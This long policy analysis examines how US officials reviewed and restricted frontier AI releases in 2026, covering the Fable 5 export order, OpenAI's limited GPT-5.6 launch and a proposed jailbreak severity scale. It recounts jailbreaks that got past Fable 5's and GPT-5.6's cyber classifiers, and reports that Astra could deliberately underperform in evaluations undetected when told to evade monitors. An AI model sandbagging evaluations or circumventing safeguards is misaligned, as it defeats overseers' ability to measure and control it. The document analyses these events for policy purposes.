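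If the review began only once the framework was complete, it took about a month at most, which would fit the order's limit. Altman did not say what officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything in response, so the review's effect on the release is unclear.

OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with businesses, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Before launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that a group of testers would be the first to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and that wider access for defenders would follow. OpenAI had good reason of its own to release the model gradually, because Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop new attacks across many well-protected systems without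 a person guiding each step. The NSA's threshold presumably covers such a model, though neither side has said whether it does.

Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, as Forlini reports, and later said it was using the voluntary process for Gemini 4 Argon. There appears to be no public account of a government review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model may have fallen below the threshold, been reviewed without publicity, or never been submitted, and customers, rivals and members of Congress have no way to tell which.

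The process has worked in the sense that leading companies use it, and it did not obviously delay Astra for long. It is harder to judge whether it makes anyone safer, because a review that found nothing wrong would look the same from outside as one that found and fixed a serious problem.

### What a cyber benchmark misses

The order designates models based only on their hacking ability. This made sense in June, when Mythos Preview had just shown what AI could do to software, and the NSA knows the subject well. But the voluntary process would not formally cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen if it was poor at attacking networks. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, though on a much smaller budget, and biology is part of its planned work.

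A cyber threshold will often cover models that are dangerous in other ways, because the frontier models that are best at hacking tend to be strong in other fields too. This overlap is least reliable for models that developers have trained further in one field.

A capability benchmark is also weak evidence of whether a model can be trusted to stay under control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most respects and breaks security restrictions less often, but is harder to monitor. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected.

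That last finding matters for the NSA's test because a model that hid part of its ability could score below the threshold and escape designation. OpenAI saw this mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is evidence that Astra can underperform unnoticed, but not that it tends to. Still, a government that relies on a single score should want to know how easily a model could fake it. The British institute's work on alignment and monitorability addresses that question more directly than harder hacking exercises would.

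### The dispute over secrecy

The administration has said little about why it keeps the framework private. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

There are fairly good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Its tasks may draw on flaws or techniques that the NSA wants to keep to itself, and publishing them would help attackers. A developer that knew the exact pass mark could also tune a model to score just below it. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Officials could publish how long a review lasts, who takes part, how they choose trusted partners and what a developer can do if it disagrees, without telling attackers anything useful.

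Secrecy makes planning harder, especially for companies with little government contact. A company in regular contact can ask whether its next model will be covered, but if it submits the model only when it is nearly finished, the answer may arrive after it has booked computing capacity and promised customers a date. Outsiders also cannot see whether officials raise the threshold as models improve. If the threshold stays the same, the process will eventually apply to smaller companies that never saw the rules.

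More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The three companies that commented on the draft had an advantage over those that could not. Nolan reports that smaller firms also fear customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", even though no such label exists.

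The framework reportedly leaves out most companies with less advanced systems, so reviews fall on the largest developers, while their smaller competitors can release models without one. No smaller firm has yet shown publicly that it lost a customer or a launch because of the framework. The company most at risk is probably a small developer of closed models approaching the frontier, because it could cross the threshold without knowing that the threshold applied to it.

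The power to choose partners worries critics more than the burden of testing does. Early access to the best model is valuable, and the public cannot see who gets it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The example comes from a liberal think tank, but nothing public rules it out. The order ties early access to secure innovation and the security of critical infrastructure, but states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

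Allied governments are in a similar position. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. The framework evidently did not stop the British institute from testing Astra. A stricter reading for a later model would hurt the US government too, which would lose a second opinion from a body that has often told the public more than CAISI has.

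## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released on 9 June. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

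The order came closer than any earlier case to what advocates of selective restriction have in mind. Officials knew about the release beforehand, acted within about a day of hearing of a specific danger, and named two models instead of a whole class. They also used a legal power, whereas in April the White House had limited Mythos Preview through an informal objection.

The two models are the same network, but Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. Fable 5 did only about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers pass cybersecurity requests to the older model. The danger of Fable 5 therefore depended on whether a user could get past the classifiers.

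### One day from warning to shutdown

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5 in the days after its release. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government heard about it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day.

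Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

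A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of its plan to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that nobody objected. Anthropic also says it received explicit approval. US officials, Britain's AISI and private firms had helped to test the safeguards before launch. Despite this notice and testing, the government learned of this jailbreak from customers two days after release. Pre-release testing covers only what the testers think to try, which is a good reason to have some way to act on a model already in use.

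### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (NewsTimes, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026), but he did not ban the models outright. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Releasing the technology to a French engineer in San Francisco would count as an export to France unless she had permanent residence.

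To comply and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, which it had no reliable way to check. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties for violations. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including people the company might need to fix the jailbreak. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* notes that the order would stay in force until the department revised or rescinded it by another letter.

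Nationality has little to do with the danger of a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same prompt. *The Anthropic episode*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that the order applied to foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool available right away. That seems right, since officials had asked Anthropic that afternoon to take the models down altogether, and a global shutdown achieved that.

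The order named only two models but stopped a very broad range of uses. Fable 5's users lost help with essays, spreadsheets and ordinary programming because of a dispute about cybersecurity. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send every request involving code to Opus 4.8 until it had repaired the classifier. That would have annoyed programmers but left other users unaffected. Sources told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that officials had hastily deployed a blunt instrument instead of a scalpel.

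### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

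Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that an expert told Reuters the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls.

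The scope was new too. Earlier letters covered physical goods and specific buyers, while this one applied to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for such a broad scope on these grounds. It also points out that BIS had long held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Three BIS opinions taking that position, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

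The answer to this question determines whether export law can cover a closed model at all. The law fits weights best, since a copy of them is a working model, but Anthropic's weights never leave the servers it uses, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers another theory, under which a dangerous answer sent to a user abroad could be an export even if the model stayed in the country. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and attack software may be such an item.

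That theory matches the actual worry. But it would support a ban on dangerous answers, and a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's order did not mention individual answers or specify which controlled items they might help to build.

The government could also argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this practice, called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares it to reverse engineering software. The deemed export rules cover source code, which people can read, but exclude the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from the compiled version to the source code. If that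 possibility doesn't make sharing a compiled program a controlled release, distillation probably doesn't make a chat session one.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public. Lawyers were more doubtful once they could read it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

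The legal argument for the order was weak, but Anthropic had to obey the letter within hours or risk prosecution, and a lawsuit would have taken much longer. Anthropic complied and negotiated. An official whose legal authority is doubtful can therefore restrict a model for weeks, which may be a large part of its time as the best model available.

### The government's case

Officials published no technical evidence, but their statements make a coherent argument. Anthropic had said that abilities like those of Mythos were too dangerous to release without strong protection, so officials feared that anyone who got past Fable 5's classifiers could use them. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. On this view, the same jailbreak is more serious in Fable 5 than in a weaker model because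 it gives access to more dangerous abilities.

Officials cited more than Amazon's report. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* relays their claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full cyber abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

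The rest of the case concerns Anthropic's conduct. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another official describing export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order, and they thought a company that had warned so strongly about Mythos should have paused the model while it checked the jailbreak.

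People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. The two versions may describe the same conversations. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. The officials had just heard from the NSA and could easily have taken this as a refusal.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, which has little to do with jailbreaks. This concern fits an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive the model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked. According to Herrera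 and Nolan's summary of *The Washington Post*'s reporting, the White House first threatened export controls over that episode, and the NSA was pushing for them before Fable 5 was released.

The older quarrel explains why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Anthropic sold Mythos 5 to trusted partners without the cyber safeguards, so a way around them gave its users nothing new. If the jailbreak had been the only concern, an order against Fable 5 would have been enough. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the motive. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that officials had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. A company cannot fix a problem that nobody has mentioned to it. A public statement of reasons would have shown whether the order was also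 a response to suspected Chinese access.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had got nothing from Fable 5 that less capable models couldn't provide. They had used it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

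Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but some outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on international controls for hacking tools, read the research after Anthropic sent it to her. She said the researchers had given Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and, after a refusal, had used several manual steps to get scripts for testing repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

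CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the letter's claim that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at this work. This defence is weaker than it looks because Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. Officials who treated the underlying model as exceptional were accepting the company's own claim.

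The comparison with weaker models shows that the outputs in Amazon's report were harmless, or at least available without Fable 5. It does not show what else the technique could have produced. The researchers tested known and fairly simple flaws, so their results don't show whether the model would also have found difficult ones. If the classifier let the requests through because they looked harmless, a more dangerous request would probably have failed, but if the technique stopped the classifier from recognizing harmful requests, it could have unlocked much more. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The NSA apparently believed that the guardrails could be removed, but it has not published its reasons.

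An experiment could have settled this by testing Fable 5 on hard, unpublished flaws, using the technique, and comparing its results with those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. If Fable 5 performed like Opus 4.8, the safeguards were still serving their main purpose. The government and Anthropic may have run a similar test during the two weeks of talks, but neither has said so. There was no time for one on 12 June.

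Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick the same question on 18 June. Their letter, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the law on emerging technologies. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and said that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

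### What it took to lift the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington within days, and the department eased the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards against diversion of Mythos 5 were in place. He allowed access for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

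So the version without cyber safeguards came back five days before the version with them. This makes sense if the main concern is who the users are. A government can check a hundred organisations, but Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its return depended on the safeguards.

For Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that, in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published the results.

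CAISI's reported verdict is awkward for the government because it also covers the old safeguards, which were in place when Lutnick signed the order. CAISI apparently thought well of them, and Kessler had named it as the place where the department assesses models. The verdict doesn't contradict the NSA, since strong safeguards can still have a hole, but it makes the hole look more like something to patch than a reason to withdraw the product.

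The 99% figure also measures performance against only one known technique, the one Anthropic trained the classifier to catch, so it is little evidence of how the classifier will perform against new ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but has not said how much more often, so outsiders cannot weigh the harm to users against the benefit to the public.

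Some of that loss was temporary. According to Anthropic's system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, the model allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had restricted. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do similar work. Within months, Anthropic was openly offering a type of help that had set off a worldwide shutdown in June. Other safeguards and better monitoring may explain the change, and other models had improved in the meantime.

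The settlement covered more than the jailbreak. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's agreement to work on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, and to provide staff to work with government testers and computing capacity for the testers' research. These measures may be sensible, but the government obtained them while keeping Anthropic's best product off the market.

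Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. No US law required Anthropic to get approval before releasing Fable 5.

### A score for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

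The scale combines four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different targets and attack types it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level, for example if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as CJS-0.

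Anthropic's facts and the officials' facts lead to very different scores for the June jailbreak.

| Part of the score | On the facts given by Anthropic and Moussouris | On the facts given by officials |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since weaker models did the same | High, since it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Narrow: finding and fixing flaws in code | Broad, if all cyber abilities were open |
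| Ease of weaponization | Low: several manual steps | No details published |
| Discoverability | Uncertain: the report was private | High: six companies found a workaround within days |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Nearly all the disagreement is about the first row, capability gain, which officials can test by giving the same tasks to other models. If they had done so before sending the letter, they would have known whether Amazon's examples justified it. They could also have asked the company for harder tests if they suspected the examples didn't show everything.

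However, the draft favours a company in Anthropic's position. Its rule on zero capability gain makes the company's main argument of 12 June a complete defence. The score also depends on which outputs the assessor looks at, and a jailbreak tried only on easy tasks will always seem to add no capability.

Scoring jailbreaks by comparison with existing tools creates another difficulty. Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable for a single flaw. But when the same rule is applied to whole classes of ability, one developer who releases a powerful model with poor safeguards lowers the scores for jailbreaks of every other developer's models.

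*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a similar scale but usefully adds a measure of whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. A model that answers one forbidden question is much less useful to an attacker than one that will work on an intrusion for hours. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against models from across the industry, so that the company whose product is at stake would no longer determine the score.

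### Would the same standard stop every release?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a standard of recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak, if applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Whether that is true depends on the standard the government used.

If any jailbreak is enough to justify an order, Anthropic is right, because no frontier developer could meet a standard of zero jailbreaks. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and OpenAI kept the model on sale. In tests of Anthropic's safeguards reported in January, more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but testers still found narrower ones. CNAS also reports, from Fable 5's own documentation, that AISI developed a jailbreak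 of that model for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

Officials described a narrower standard. They were worried about jailbreaks of models at least as capable as Mythos, and in June they thought no other company had such a model. Under that standard, GPT-5.5 could stay on sale despite a worse jailbreak because it was less capable. Releases of less capable models would have continued, so Anthropic's claim was too strong. But the claim would have become more accurate as rivals caught up with Mythos and a fixed threshold came to cover most new flagship models.

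Some officials put more weight on Anthropic's response than on the flaw. One source told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Developers could accept a rule requiring them to do one or the other if it gave them reasonable time. Ninety minutes is enough to switch a model off but not to train and test a new classifier, which took Anthropic and the government more than two weeks. If every serious report took a model offline for two weeks, a developer with a three-month lead could lose much of it after only a few reports.

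The government eventually accepted imperfect protection against jailbreaks. Fable 5 went back on sale even though Anthropic said publicly that it was probably impossible to make any model jailbreak-proof, and OpenAI and others later released stronger models. The feared halt did not happen, mainly because officials applied the strictest version of the standard only to Anthropic, and only briefly.

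They did keep the threat. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order. That path is formally voluntary, but a developer that had seen Fable 5 go offline within hours had good reason to treat it as compulsory. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release of its next model at the government's request.

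## GPT-5.6: a release limited at the government's request

GPT-5.6 is a family of three OpenAI models: Sol (the flagship), Terra (mid-priced) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). OpenAI had planned to release all three to the public on 26 June 2026. US officials asked it to hold back, so that day it gave the models to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after further government testing.

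The US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had received an order two weeks earlier. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

### How the limit came about

OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer or to allow so few at launch.

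The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office. Altman told his staff about it on Wednesday 24 June. By then OpenAI had shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, but Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had approved it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. So even a company in close contact with the White House could not be sure whose approval it needed.

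It is unclear how much control officials had over the list. In a memo to employees on 25 June, Altman described officials as "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, by the company's account, it supplied names and officials gave feedback, which could mean anything from advice to a veto. The memo is probably more reliable, since Altman wrote it to tell employees how the launch would work, but there appears to be no public account of officials turning down a company.

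OpenAI complied with the government's request, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company accepted the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that the public launch would follow on Thursday and that it was "expanding preview access globally now", as quoted by 9to5Mac. By the next day Axios had reported, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted", and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. But Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’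 during talks with U.S.* that OpenAI itself said government leaders had given it a green light.

### What officials tested and what OpenAI changed

An unnamed source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Published tests partly support this for Sol. Britain's AISI tested Sol on the same 32-step simulated network attack it had used for Mythos Preview. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, and 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But Irregular, a security firm, rated Sol's attacking skills as equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5's. In OpenAI's own tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit but could not assemble a complete one by itself.

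CAISI did the government's testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Neither has published what CAISI tested or found. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included a section on CAISI's cyber evaluation. The cyber and safeguards sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) include results from Irregular and AISI but none from CAISI. The public therefore learned less from CAISI's work on GPT-5.6, whose release depended on that work, than from its work on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released freely.

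On the day of the public release, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he named none. According to Quartz (2026), he said federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, in a process that involved Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

Irregular's results and the rates at which the models refused dangerous biology requests are identical in the system cards OpenAI published on 26 June and 9 July. This suggests that OpenAI did not change the underlying models, though it may not have repeated the tests. The July card adds that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI called this a more conservative approach and gave users a way to retry blocked prompts on a weaker model.

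The stricter blocking could be one of Altman's changes. But OpenAI compared Sol with earlier models and not with the June preview, so the safeguards may have been that strict from the start. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 81.6% of the dangerous cyber examples in a test set, close to the 80.6% it caught in July.

The delay gave outside testers more time. Four private firms began attacking the models' safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the public launch. If it had released the models to everyone on 26 June, as planned, that work would have been unfinished.

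AISI also tested the safeguards, and in every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. AISI's testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and instant feedback on what the classifiers flagged. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

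GPT-5.6 went on sale anyway, four weeks after the government forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. Officials may have had a good reason for treating the two models differently. Perhaps it mattered that OpenAI was fixing problems before launch, or perhaps officials had learned in June that no safeguard is perfect. They have not explained their decision, so other developers can't tell how many known weaknesses the government will accept.

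### One limit for three models

The case for holding back Sol is weaker for Terra and Luna. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, Luna did better than GPT-5.4 but worse than GPT-5.5, which had been on sale to the public since April. Terra did better than GPT-5.5 on those tests but roughly matched it on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports OpenAI's view that neither Terra nor Luna advances the frontier.

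There is an argument for including the smaller models. OpenAI rated all three models "High" for both cyber and biological risk, the first time it had given smaller models in a family that rating. Luna's output costs $6 per million tokens (the fragments of text developers charge for), against $30 for Sol, so an attacker could buy five times as much for the same money. Luna also lacks a safeguard that Sol and Terra have, a classifier that monitors the network's internal activity and can pause an answer before the user sees it.

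But GPT-5.5 had the same "High" cyber rating and was on open sale throughout. Officials have not said publicly that low prices or lighter safeguards made Luna more dangerous than a stronger model already on the market. It is also unclear whether they asked for limits on all three models by name or only on "GPT-5.6", which would have covered the whole family.

The limit was not very selective in what it stopped. It applied to one family of models, but it kept the public from using even the weakest of them for any purpose, including office work and medical questions. Officials could have asked OpenAI to hold back only Sol, or to release all three models with advanced cyber work blocked for everyone except vetted users.

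In August, OpenAI did something close to the second of these. It offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, only to authorised users, while Sol stayed on general sale. The Next Web reported that, by OpenAI's internal measure, the cyber version completed 95.0% of requests for advanced help such as chaining exploits together, and Sol with its standard safeguards completed 1.5%. These results show that OpenAI could separate the sensitive function from the rest of the product within weeks. However, the figure for Sol dates from after the July changes, so it does not prove that the June version could have gone on sale with the same protection.

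### A request compared with an order

Lutnick's order against Fable 5 had a weak legal basis, but it was in writing, so lawyers could examine it, members of Congress could ask about it, and a customer could sue to have it set aside. For GPT-5.6, officials published neither a request for the limit nor reasons for it, and the explanation about "Mythos-like" capability comes from an anonymous source. OpenAI and customers left off the list of 20 therefore had no comparable order to challenge in court.

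OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes the same point about the White House's earlier request over Mythos, when the government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already poor relationship. By late June, the order against Fable 5 had given officials a stronger threat.

The request also did less damage. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so no paying customer's product broke, and OpenAI could add companies without waiting for a new licence. Officials did not have to fit their worry about hacking into an export law, so they could ask for exactly the restriction they needed. That makes including Luna harder to excuse than the breadth of the Fable order, which followed partly from the law that Lutnick used.

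### Was this licensing?

Under de facto licensing, no law requires developers to get approval for a release, but in practice they wait for it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) applied the idea to GPT-5.6 on the day of the limited launch. It argues that the June executive order claimed to set up voluntary testing but created an involuntary system of approval before release, and that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

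The Center for American Progress, which is well to the left of the foundation, reached a similar conclusion in August. It argued that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together amounted to one. Officials had removed one company's models from the market, decided who got early access to another company's model, and then reportedly cleared that model's public release. The Center saw the Fable order as an implicit threat to every later developer, and OpenAI's consent as voluntary in name only.

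Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, objected mainly to the lack of a standard. He called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system for what is going to get approved", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed. An industry adviser said companies were "walking on eggshells" and were wary of asking for clarity in case the government imposed export controls on them.

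The administration's defenders can point out that the episode was mild. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and the public waited 13 days. Officials were also working towards regular procedures, which became the August framework, and Altman expected the next review to be "much smoother". The request is also evidence against the suspicion that officials issued the Fable order simply to punish Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, intensely disliked the policy but was glad to see that evidence. He also thought the first few weeks of such a delay mostly did no harm, since developers need time for other work before a release anyway.

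The critics are right that the release worked like a de facto licence. OpenAI had a finished product and a launch date, but it waited until officials were satisfied. Altman told staff that accepting the limit was the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible, which implies that he expected a refusal to delay it longer. The White House is correct that no law required permission, but a de facto licence is by definition one that the law does not require.

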